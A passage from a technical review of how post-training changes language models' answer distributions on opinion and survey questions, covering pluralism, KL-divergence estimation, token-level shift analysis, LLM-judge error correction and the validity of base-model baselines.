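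Shuffling also increased every distance in the table, for post-trained models at least as much as for their base models. So both kinds of model had some information about which answers Americans prefer, and there is no sign here that post-training removed it (though shuffling can increase the distance more for a narrow distribution, by moving its peak to the wrong answer). On the personality inventory, the Llama 2 13B base model scored 0.42 with or without shuffling, so its preferences among the answers brought it no closer to people. Its chat version scored 0.46 unshuffled and 0.53 shuffled.

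Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, varied the temperature of the post-trained Llama 3.2 1B to study a similar question. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's on OpinionQA was 0.22. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions cut this to 0.17, and the reduction is a fair estimate of how much general overconfidence contributed. Choosing the best temperature for each question cut it to 0.11, but that figure overstates how well the model matches the public, because where the model favours a different answer from the public, a high temperature reduces the distance by making its answers almost evenly spread. Jo did not test the base model, so the experiment can't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

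### Several views in one answer

The survey studies ask a model for a single letter, but assistants normally write paragraphs, which can contain several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that including several views in one answer largely makes up for the variety that post-training seems to remove. They put 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, five times each, and had GPT-4 classify the answers. Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's presented both sides. The chat model's answers also varied less from one sample to the next and were longer, averaging 412 words compared with the base model's 37.

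Sorensen and colleagues define two kinds of pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as people in some population do. It has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which it can do in one response. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. According to Lake and colleagues, post-training replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism.

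A narrower distribution of answers may be less of a loss than it appears. Suppose a base model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the chat version always explains both positions. The total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, and entropy falls from 0.69 nats to 0. But someone who asks the question once gets both views from the chat version and only one from the base model.

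Lake and colleagues also looked for useful content that the chat model had lost. On 50 open-ended questions, they compared sampled answers from the base model with an answer from the chat model. GPT-4 tended to rate base answers as less helpful the more content they had that the chat answer lacked. Much of the lost variety was therefore irrelevant or low-quality text.

I don't think this settles the matter for contested questions. GPT-4 is itself a post-trained model, and it might rate an opinion as unhelpful because it is unusual. The label "both" doesn't show which arguments an answer includes, how much space each gets or whether a third position is missing. Some of the 434 questions also aren't disputes about values. One asks about dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and presenting both sides wouldn't do much to improve that answer.

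*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test that compares the views in an answer with those people hold. It recommends checking separately for less common views, because an overall score can hide their absence. Some evidence already points against Lake and colleagues. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which post-trained models under-represented the range of human views on open questions.

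Their argument also doesn't apply when a model has to choose. A multiple-choice survey answer, a vote or a recommendation can't contain both sides, and post-training still narrows the range of answers in those cases.

### Newer model pairs

Newer pairs show the same pattern as these models, which are now several generations old. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Spectrum Tuning*. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers rose after post-training from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. These divergences can't be compared directly with the distances from 2024. Across seven datasets, the post-trained model was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons.

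One of the seven datasets involves random draws from an urn, a task that doesn't call for an opinion. Post-training more than doubled the divergence there for Gemma and more than tripled it for Qwen, while Llama was the one exception to the pattern. Other work finds the same narrowing on neutral tasks. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, post-trained models drawing from a stated distribution missed it by more than their base models did, by 0.15 in total variation for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. More pretraining on code didn't have this effect, so extra training alone doesn't explain it.

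In the number-choosing experiment of *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, OLMo 2 7B chose almost evenly among 30 numbers before post-training. Its most likely number had a probability of 0.045, compared with 0.033 for an even spread. Post-training generally made models much more likely to choose one particular number, but that number was not the same in every model. Evidently, post-training can lead a model to give an answer with high probability even though nobody set out to teach it that answer. A confident answer from a post-trained model on a contested question is therefore weak evidence that its developers or raters wanted that answer.

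Grief-Albert and colleagues' results suggest that base models do more than hedge. When the models answered as members of the public, the Qwen3 14B base model had an average total variation of 0.263 from the real answers, compared with 0.458 for the post-trained version. An even spread would have scored 0.271, so the base model was barely better by this measure. But an even spread would not differ between Democrats and Republicans, and the base models' answers did differ between groups. Across six political, economic and religious groups, these differences correlated with the real ones at 0.61 to 0.75 and were about 70% as large.

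For the post-trained models, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.59. These models made the differences between groups about twice as large as in reality, giving each group something like its stereotype. The base models' advantage is not equally clear in every pair. For the 32B Olmo pair, the correlations were almost identical, at 0.61 for the base model and 0.59 for the post-trained one. The base and post-trained models also received different prompts, and a chat template can itself narrow the answers.

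Post-training does not seem to erase a model's information about the range of opinion. When Grief-Albert and colleagues prompted the 32B Olmo models to estimate the survey percentages directly, the post-trained model's estimates were closer than the base model's, with an average total variation of 0.185 against 0.223.

Written answers also become less varied after post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from versions of Olmo 3 7B and measured how much they differed in meaning. On PRISM, the collection of value-related prompts, this variety was 78% lower in the version that reasons before answering than in the base model. In open-ended tasks, vocabulary often became more varied even as the meanings converged, so the narrowing would not have shown up in a count of different words.

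A loss of variety in meaning doesn't show which views have gone. The reasoning model's answers to PRISM still contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected several points of view or inconsistency. They also tested how much of the lost variety came only from removing mistakes, as Lake and colleagues' account would imply. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following exact instructions. Nobody can make this calculation for a contested question, because there are no agreed correct answers.

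A model can learn to answer questions without its range of answers narrowing. Sorensen and colleagues trained their three base models on tasks with many valid outputs, such as survey answers from different people and repeated random draws. The trained models put over 90% of their probability on the offered answers, compared with about 50% for the base models. Their divergences on GlobalOpinionQA were 0.077, 0.090 and 0.091, similar to or lower than the base models'.

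### The range a model can still reach when asked

A model might give one view by default and still argue for others when a user asks it to. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training in one direction affects both. They start from the formula for the model that best satisfies the PPO objective:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference copy. The log-odds of one answer against another therefore change by the difference in their rewards divided by λ. Suppose the reference copy gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and one has a reward 0.1 higher, perhaps because a slight majority of raters preferred it. With λ at 0.1, the probability of that answer rises to 73%. With λ at 0.02, it rises to over 99%, and it would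 reach about 99% even if the reference copy had given that answer a probability of only 40%. A small reward difference can therefore reverse the typical answer and remove almost all of the range.

Dierking and colleagues used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each reflecting one end of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one end, then tested them on new questions. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions early in the first pass through the data, even where they had originally leaned the other way. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but written answers moved in the same direction.

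The models also became harder to steer. At first they could take either side when told to, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. This training was deliberately one-sided, unlike commercial post-training, but Sorensen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in released models. On tasks such as predicting a particular person's answers from a few examples, ordinary post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7.

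Dierking and colleagues tested whether their models were unwilling to express the other view or unable to identify it. They showed a model the description of a value and asked which of the two actions matched it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also chose the wrong action here. Training it only to match actions to values restored much of its ability to take the other side when instructed, but its default answers stayed mostly as the one-sided training had left them.

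## How can the shift be measured in written answers?

Multiple-choice answers can be compared by counting how often each model picks each option, but written replies almost never match word for word, even when they come from the same model. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities that the base model and the post-trained model give to the same text, either as a whole or token by token. They can also sort the replies into a short list of stances and count those.

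### The divergence between whole texts

With public weights, a program can compute the probability of a given text under either model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, including the token that ends it. KL divergence keeps the form it had for answer options, with texts in their place:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y | x) log [Q(y | x) / P(y | x)]

Here x is the question, Q is the post-trained model, P is the base model, and the sum runs over every possible text y. Nobody can list every text, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling answers from the post-trained model, scoring each answer under both models and averaging the log-probability ratios. An answer with a log-probability of −120 nats under the post-trained model and −155 under the base model has a log-probability ratio of 35 nats.

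This average approaches the true KL divergence as the number of samples grows, but it is noisy. An answer contributes a negative number when the base model assigns it a higher probability than the post-trained model does. With few samples, the estimate can therefore be negative, though a KL divergence never is.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by using probabilities that the simple average leaves out. Suppose that at one position the post-trained model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the base model gives each 0.5. The simple average uses 0.59 nats if the sampled token is "yes" and −1.61 if it is "no". The exact divergence at that position is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or 0.37 nats, whichever token was sampled. Amini and colleagues compute this exact divergence at every position of each sampled text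 and add up the results. The method works because the KL divergence between whole texts equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves. The estimate can't be negative, and it takes little extra computation because the models have already computed all the probabilities.

Amini and colleagues measured the gain using a version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, that writes film reviews. They trained it with DPO to write positive reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 review openings. The trained model's average divergence from the original was 6.76. The exact method cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample per opening, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. The first reduction roughly halves the variance, so a researcher needs about half as many samples for the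 same precision.

A popular alternative adds P/Q − 1 to each log ratio, which keeps every term from going negative. When tested, it gave 6.28 instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem came from rare negative reviews that were still likely under the original model but that the trained model hardly ever wrote, because P/Q is enormous for such texts.

The method of Amini and colleagues can have a higher variance than the simple average, although they presented a proof that it never does. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), including two of the original team, give a counterexample in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. The simple average can have the lower variance when the noise at one token cancels against what follows, for instance when a token with a negative log ratio leads into a passage where the models diverge strongly.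 In practice, though, the wider family of estimators that includes this method reduced the variance for losses and divergences in every configuration they tested, in the best case by as much as drawing 17 times as many samples would. They also describe a weighted mix of the two estimators that, with the best weight, can't have a higher variance than the simple average.

A precise estimate can still be hard to interpret, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, a 50-token answer has a divergence of 5 nats and a 500-token answer has 50. A model pair can therefore score higher only because the post-trained model writes longer answers. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length, but the one sentence that gives an opinion then counts for less in a long, polite answer.

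### Which tokens change

A token-by-token comparison shows where in an answer the two models differ. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues introduced a simple version in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). The post-trained model writes an answer, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the base model receives the question and the answer so far, and ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The position is unshifted if the post-trained model's token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

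When Llama 2 7B was compared with its chat version on more than 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. The other 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5–7% that Lin and colleagues report for three model pairs, two built on Llama 2 and one on Mistral. Frequently shifted tokens included "However", "cannot", "Here", "Thank" and "sorry". The models differed most near the start of an answer. Because most shifted tokens were stylistic, Lin and colleagues took the results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

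Later work found the same concentration in larger models. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) applied the ranking to Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B, and found that base models are usually uncertain at the positions where the ranking changes. In one test, the base model's first choice had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted ones.

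How far a model shifts depends on the training method. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another.

| Source | Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
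| Zhang and colleagues | before and after SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | before and after GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After SFT, the shifted tokens included many words typical of the training problems' style, such as "requested" and "allowed". After GRPO, they were mostly calculation words, such as "count" and "sum". The models that Zhang and colleagues started from seem to have been post-trained already, so their figures cover only the additional training, not the whole distance from a base model. But *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found a lower KL divergence after reinforcement learning than after SFT in models trained on mathematics.

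### Few changed tokens can mean a large change

A model with 95% of its tokens unshifted can still have changed a great deal on a contested question.

Suppose that a base model would answer "Should the country close its borders?" with "Yes" at a probability of 0.95 and "No" at 0.04. After post-training the two probabilities are reversed, and the model writes "No" followed by 199 tokens of argument. At each of those 199 positions, the base model is conditioned on an answer that begins with "No", and it may well continue in the same direction. If it does, the ranking counts 99.5% of the tokens as unshifted. The remaining token, "No", counts as marginal because it was the base model's second choice, so the ranking finds no shifted tokens even though the model's answer has reversed.

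The ranking also misses changes that leave the first choice in place. If the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.55 to 0.99, the position still counts as unshifted, even though the model has gone from answering "Yes" about half the time to almost always. The ranking can therefore miss the narrowing of answers after post-training. The exact divergence at each token would register both changes, since it uses the probabilities and not only their order.

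Changed tokens that seem stylistic can also affect an answer's content. Lin and colleagues list "However" as a stylistic token, but in an answer that has just made the case for a policy, the word usually introduces the case against that policy.

Swapping a few tokens between a base model and its post-trained version can change accuracy substantially. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The divergence between the base model and one of these versions, SimpleRL, was close to zero at over 98% of positions. The team then let the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, but took the next token from SimpleRL wherever the two models diverged strongly. Replacing under 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution,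 raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching SimpleRL's. Putting about 29 base-model tokens into each of SimpleRL's solutions lowered its accuracy to 8%.

Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, but swapping them changed the rest of the solution. The second version had changed more, and recovering its much larger gain, from 8% to 44%, required swapping 7.8% of the tokens. SFT on the same base model produced changes at many more positions.

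Fei and colleagues got a similar result by inserting tokens from a small assistant into a large base model's answers whenever the base model's uncertainty about the next token was high. This replaced about a tenth of the tokens and raised Llama 2 70B's average score on 11 benchmarks from 33.8 to 57.9, slightly above the 56.7 of its chat version. The result supports Lin and colleagues' finding that post-training's effects are concentrated in a few tokens. Because changing a few tokens can have a large effect, the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the answers change.

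In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate restyling from the other effects of post-training. They retrained only the base model's last layer, which turns its internal state into token scores, to imitate the post-trained model. For Llama 2, this removed nearly all the divergence in the first ten or so tokens and reproduced the chat models' results on tests of harmful and toxic answers. On average, it recovered only 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one example, the restyled model set out a sum in the same orderly steps as the chat model but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694, which differed by a single token.

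None of these experiments used contested questions, but the method would also apply to them. A researcher could let a base model write about immigration, replace its tokens only where the post-trained model diverges strongly, and count how many replacements it takes to change the stance.

### Separating stance from everything else

The KL divergence between whole texts does register a changed "Yes", but it adds the effect to those of every other change in wording. If each text has exactly one stance, the total splits into two parts:

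KL between texts = KL between stance distributions + average KL within each stance

The probability of a text is the probability of its stance times the probability of the text given that stance. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is therefore the sum of a stance term and a wording term. Averaging this sum over the post-trained model's answers gives the formula, with each stance weighted by how often that model takes it.

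The invented case below has only four possible texts. Each supports or opposes a policy, and each is either blunt or polite.

| Text | Base model | First post-trained model | Second post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, blunt | 0.49 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Support, polite | 0.01 | 0.855 | 0.495 |
| Oppose, blunt | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Oppose, polite | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.495 |
| KL between stances | – | 0.37 nats | 0 |
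| KL within stances | – | 3.52 nats | 3.82 nats |
| Total KL from base | – | 3.89 nats | 3.82 nats |

The first post-trained model supports the policy 90% of the time, whereas the base model is evenly split. The second is still evenly split and has only become more polite. The two models have almost the same total divergence from the base model because the change of stance accounts for just 9% of the first model's divergence.

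In real answers, stance's share of the divergence will usually be smaller still. If the base model is evenly split between two stances, the divergence between stances can't exceed 0.69 nats, even when the post-trained model always takes the same side. The rest of the divergence has no such limit and grows with the length of the answer. Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model only to write more favourable film reviews, and it already diverged from the original model by 6.76.

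A very small total does limit how far stances can have shifted, though, because the divergence in stances can never exceed the total. By Pinsker's inequality, a total of 0.02 nats means that at most 10% of the probability has moved between stances. At 6.76 nats, the inequality gives no useful limit.

"Style" is also too narrow a name for the part of the shift within stances, which includes everything the stance label leaves out. One model might oppose immigration because of its effect on wages and another because of hostility to foreigners. If both answers are labeled "oppose", the difference in their reasons counts as style.

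### Labelling the stance of each answer

To measure only the shift in stance, researchers have to read the answers or have a program read them. Most now use a second language model as a judge. The changes in support, neutrality and opposition that Bhatia and colleagues report are measurements of this kind.

Both models first answer each question many times, with the same sampling settings and length limit. Fifty or a hundred answers per question is reasonable, though even a hundred from each model leave a small-sample bias of up to about 0.08 in total variation when three stances are equally common.

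The judge then receives the question and one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and chooses support, neutral or oppose. The instructions should define these labels relative to a fixed statement, such as "The country should reduce immigration". Otherwise "support" could mean support for immigration in one answer and for restrictions in the next. The shares of the three labels form each model's stance distribution, and total variation or any of the other distances can measure the difference between the models' distributions.

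The judge makes mistakes, so people need to label some of the same answers. Two rates matter for each stance. For "support", sensitivity is the share of truly supportive answers that the judge labels as support, and specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly labels as something else. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for their effect:

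measured share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

Suppose both rates are 0.9 for both models. A rise in support from 0.30 to 0.60 then appears as a rise from 0.34 to 0.58. With these rates, every difference is multiplied by 0.8, so the measured shift is 0.24 instead of 0.30.

These errors also make rare stances look more common and common ones look rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this effect for harmful content on a large platform. If a post-trained model supported a policy every time, the same judge would label only 90% of its answers as supportive. Judge errors can therefore hide part of the narrowing that post-training causes.

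Larger problems arise when the judge reads one model's answers more accurately than the other's. That is a real danger here, because a base model's answers are often short or rambling, while an assistant's are orderly and explicit. In this invented case, the judge misses many of the base model's supportive answers:

| Model | True support | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
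| Base | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.375 |
| Post-trained | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.455 |

True support fell by 0.05, but the judge's labels show a rise of 0.08. If the true share had been 0.50 for both models, the judge's labels would still have shown a rise of 0.125.

Researchers can undo the errors by solving the formula for the true share, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

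true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With each model's own error rates, this recovers 0.50 and 0.45. Measuring the judge's error rates only on the assistant's tidy answers would save on human labels, which are expensive. But using those rates for both models would, in this example, put the estimate of the base model's share at 0.36 and increase the false rise from 0.08 to 0.09.

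*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy can vary this much with the model it grades. The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen2.5 7B on right and wrong answers, not stances. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. In one case, correcting both models' results with shared error rates made the comparison confidently favour the wrong model. On mathematics questions the same judge scored 0.52 and 0.40, and the comparison was less fragile.

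Even with separate error rates, a weak judge is a problem because the correction divides by the judge's quality score. Dividing by a score of 0.1 multiplies any chance error in the measured share by ten. Fiedler advises treating all estimates from such a judge with caution, and finds that adjusting the human-labelled average with the judge's labels works better than this correction.

For each model pair, people should label a random sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.9, estimating it from 100 truly supportive answers gives a standard error of about 0.03. When only one answer in twenty is supportive, finding 100 takes about 2,000 labels, so estimates for rare stances will usually have wide margins of error. Having two people label each answer also helps show where the stance itself is unclear. If they often disagree about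 whether hedged answers are neutral or mildly supportive, a better judge won't resolve the ambiguity.

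## Can a base model's answers serve as a starting point?

To measure how far post-training has moved a model, we need to know where it started. Base models often give balanced answers to contested questions, which can mean several things. The model may be neutral, meaning it processes the question and favours neither side. It may not have learned which answer people tend to give. Or it may have failed at the task, so that its output hardly depends on the question. Suppose the base model supports a policy 50% of the time and the post-trained version 80%. The difference is a change of position if the base model was neutral, but it could mostly reflect a new ability to answer questions if the base model had failed at the task.

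Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 post-trained models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, ten times each. On most of the tests, the post-trained models scored left of centre and the base models scored very close to the centre.

Fine-tuning can easily give a model a political lean. Rozado moved GPT-3.5 to the left on the tests by fine-tuning it on about 34,000 snippets of left-leaning text, and to the right with a similar number of right-leaning snippets. But ordinary post-training doesn't use data like that, so the experiment doesn't establish the simplest reading, that pretraining gives a model no political lean and post-training creates one.

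On the other reading, the base models already lean left but the tests don't detect it. Rozado could not rule out that the lean comes from the pretraining text and appears only after fine-tuning, which may itself be politically neutral, teaches the model to answer. The base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers. On average, 42% of their replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the post-trained models. The program that matched replies to the tests' options gave the same result as Rozado's own judgement for 56% of a sample of base-model replies, compared with 93% for post-trained ones. Rozado therefore calls the base models' results inconclusive. Later papers sometimes omit this caveat. For example, *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) cites the study as showing that base models are "relatively unbiased".

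When a base model fails to process questions and answers at random, its score moves towards the centre. Suppose a model processes a question only a quarter of the time and otherwise picks at random between supporting and opposing a policy. If it supports the policy 80% of the time when it processes the question, it will support it 57.5% of the time overall. Post-training that only taught it to process every question would raise this to 80%, a total variation distance of 0.225, without changing its preference.

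A later study suggests that something like this happens. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined three political tests with three measures of free text: how often models used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which side their policy recommendations took, and how favourably they wrote about 290 public figures. The base models again scored near the centre on the tests, but all three text measures showed a mild left-wing lean. Post-training therefore appears to have created the lean in post-trained models if we go by the tests, but to have strengthened an existing one if we go by the free text. Rozado adds that the base models' lean may look mild only because they write incoherently, which makes any lean harder to measure.

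### Balanced answers to questions that aren't controversial

Neutrality can't explain a balanced answer to a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau questionnaire. One question asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months, and most people answer no. Another asks for the person's sex, and the answers split almost evenly. Yet each base model spread its probability across the answer choices about as widely for one question as for the other.

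With the options in their original order, larger models spread their answers more evenly across them than smaller models did. When the researchers varied the order and averaged the results, this difference disappeared, and base models of every size spread their answers almost evenly on every question. The differences between models had come mostly from a preference for certain positions and labels, above all for the option labelled "A".

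A 50–50 answer about a recent birth must come from ignorance or failure, and the strong effect of the labels suggests failure. The model may still contain the relevant information, since Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models reflected differences between political and religious groups. A bare census question with lettered options may be a poor way to elicit it.

Instruction-tuned models preferred "A" about as strongly as base models did. When averaged over answer orders, the tuned models' answers varied more in spread from question to question, but they were not consistently closer to the census. Tuning seemed to bring answers closer only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to the census, but they were closer to it than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

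If a base model's averaged answers are uniform whatever the question, its distance from the post-trained model is just the post-trained model's distance from a uniform answer, so the base model adds no information. Researchers can check for this by replacing the base model's answers with uniform ones and recalculating the distances. If the distances hardly change, the study has measured how concentrated the post-trained answers are, not how far they moved from a real starting point.

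Census questions aren't contested, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern on the opinion surveys used by Santurkar and Durmus. Models generally seemed to best represent whichever groups spread their answers most evenly. Base models had looked closest to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes, the groups whose answers are nearest to uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal views that Santurkar and colleagues found after tuning could also be an artefact of order and label effects.

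### Averaging over answer orders

The standard correction is to ask each question with the answers in every order and average the results. With two options, there are two orders. The table shows the probability of "support" for three invented base models.

| Base model | "Support" listed as A | "Support" listed as B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the label only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Evenly split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
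| Leans to support, but strongly prefers A | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The first model gives A a probability of 0.75 whatever A stands for. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define A-bias as the average probability of A minus the share it would get if all labels were equally likely, so this model's A-bias is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. A study that used only one order would report that the model mostly supports the policy or mostly opposes it, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders removes that error, but it also makes the model look the same as the second one, which is evenly split in both orders. A study should therefore report both the average and the gap between the orders, which is 0.50 for the first model and 0 for the second.

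In the third model, the content of the answers adds 1 to the log-odds of "support", and the label adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of "support" are therefore 4 in one order and −2 in the other, which correspond to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12. Their average is 0.55, which greatly understates the model's preference for "support", since the probability would be 0.73 without the label effect. If post-training removed the label effect and changed nothing else, measured support would rise from 0.55 to 0.73.

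Averaging the log-odds gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, or 73%, the right answer. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) uses this method to study seven model pairs. The method assumes that the label adds the same amount in both orders, and it becomes unreliable when a probability is close to 0 or 1, where small errors greatly change the log-odds.

### Are base models too unstable to survey?

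According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026), an earlier study, *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026), found surveys unusable on base models because the answers varied too much with the phrasing of the prompt. The earlier study's actual finding is narrower.

Labat and colleagues took questions from the European Values Study, a survey that professional teams had translated into eight languages. Each question had five answers, mostly from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The researchers varied the order of the answers (120 possibilities), the language (8), the character at the end of the prompt (3) and the type of label (2), which makes 5,760 prompts per question. For each prompt, they counted the most probable label as the model's answer. They did not reword any questions, which they list as a limitation.

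The paper's main measure is the share of prompts on which a model gives its most common answer. A model that always chose the first option would score 20%, because each of the five answers comes first in a fifth of the orders. Of more than thirty models, only seven scored above 40% on an initial set of ten questions, and all seven were post-trained. The best, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, averaged 59% over 24 questions, or 77% when the two degrees of agreement were counted as one answer and the two degrees of disagreement as another. Even this model was almost as inconsistent as possible on whether work should always come before spare time.

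No base model gave consistent answers, but the test was stricter than most studies of shifts need. It counts a model that answers differently in French and Czech as inconsistent, although this wouldn't matter in a survey conducted in English. It also keeps only the top answer. A base model with probabilities of 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19 can change its top answer when the distribution barely moves. Researchers who compare full distributions avoid this problem, but they still can't tell whether such an even spread means anything.

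*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found models relatively consistent across paraphrases. Sensitivity to wording is a separate problem from sensitivity to the order of answers, so results on one shouldn't be used as evidence about the other.

### Answer coverage

When researchers read a model's answer from the probabilities of the labels, they usually rescale those probabilities to add up to 1, which hides how likely the model was to give any of the labels. Answer coverage, which Bladon and Bent call compliance, is the share of next-token probability that falls on the offered labels, for example P(A) + P(B). It was at least 0.99 for six of their seven base models, but only 0.0004 for Mistral 7B.

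Suppose Mistral's 0.0004 were 0.0003 for A and 0.0001 for B. After rescaling, A would have 75%. If B's probability rose by 0.0002, A's share would fall to 50%. In a model with full coverage, a change of 0.0002 would move the result by 0.02 percentage points. The rescaled figure also covers only the one continuation in 2,500 that begins with a label, and there's no reason to think the model's other continuations would express the same view. Bladon and Bent keep Mistral in their analysis but mark every conclusion that depends on it.

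Low coverage can have a trivial cause. Many models have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space before it, and a program that looks up only one misses the other. Bladon and Bent add up several of these variants. For the chat version of Yi 1.5 9B, this raised typical coverage from almost zero to 0.029 and left the measured preferences almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.9996. Adding an opening bracket to the prompt, so that the model only had to supply the letter, raised coverage to at least 0.97. A reading at low coverage can therefore be sound, but researchers can't know this until they find a way to raise the coverage.

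The rules for handling missing probabilities can make a model look balanced. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), the researchers could see only the 20 most likely tokens and recorded a uniform distribution when none was a valid answer, so a model that failed at the task appeared evenly split. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) never fills in missing values, and excludes cases with coverage below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution. That is safer, but the study measures coverage on only the five most likely tokens, so a model that spreads its probability over many answers is more likely to fall below the threshold. Applied to model pairs, the same rule could remove the questions on which the base model's answers varied most. Public weights avoid this problem because researchers can compute the probability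 of every answer.

High coverage doesn't show that a model has understood the question, since a model that always answers "A" has a coverage of 1. Bladon and Bent accept that their near-neutral base models may have preferences the test doesn't reveal, even though nearly all of these models have excellent coverage.

### When the base model has already seen instructions

A base model trained on instruction data, as Olmo 3's was, may have learned some of an assistant's habits. Developers often end pretraining with a shorter phase on more carefully selected text, which can include instructions with example answers, or text written by an existing assistant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 90% of Olmo 3's pretraining computation went to broad web text and 10% to a smaller, filtered collection.

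Assistant-style text in the late phase of pretraining can move the starting point. If support for a policy is 50% after the broad phase, 60% after the late phase and 80% after post-training, comparing the released base and final models gives a shift of 20 points, but support has moved 30 points since the model first saw assistant-style text. Text written by another assistant can also give the base model some of the opinions that assistant acquired in its own post-training.

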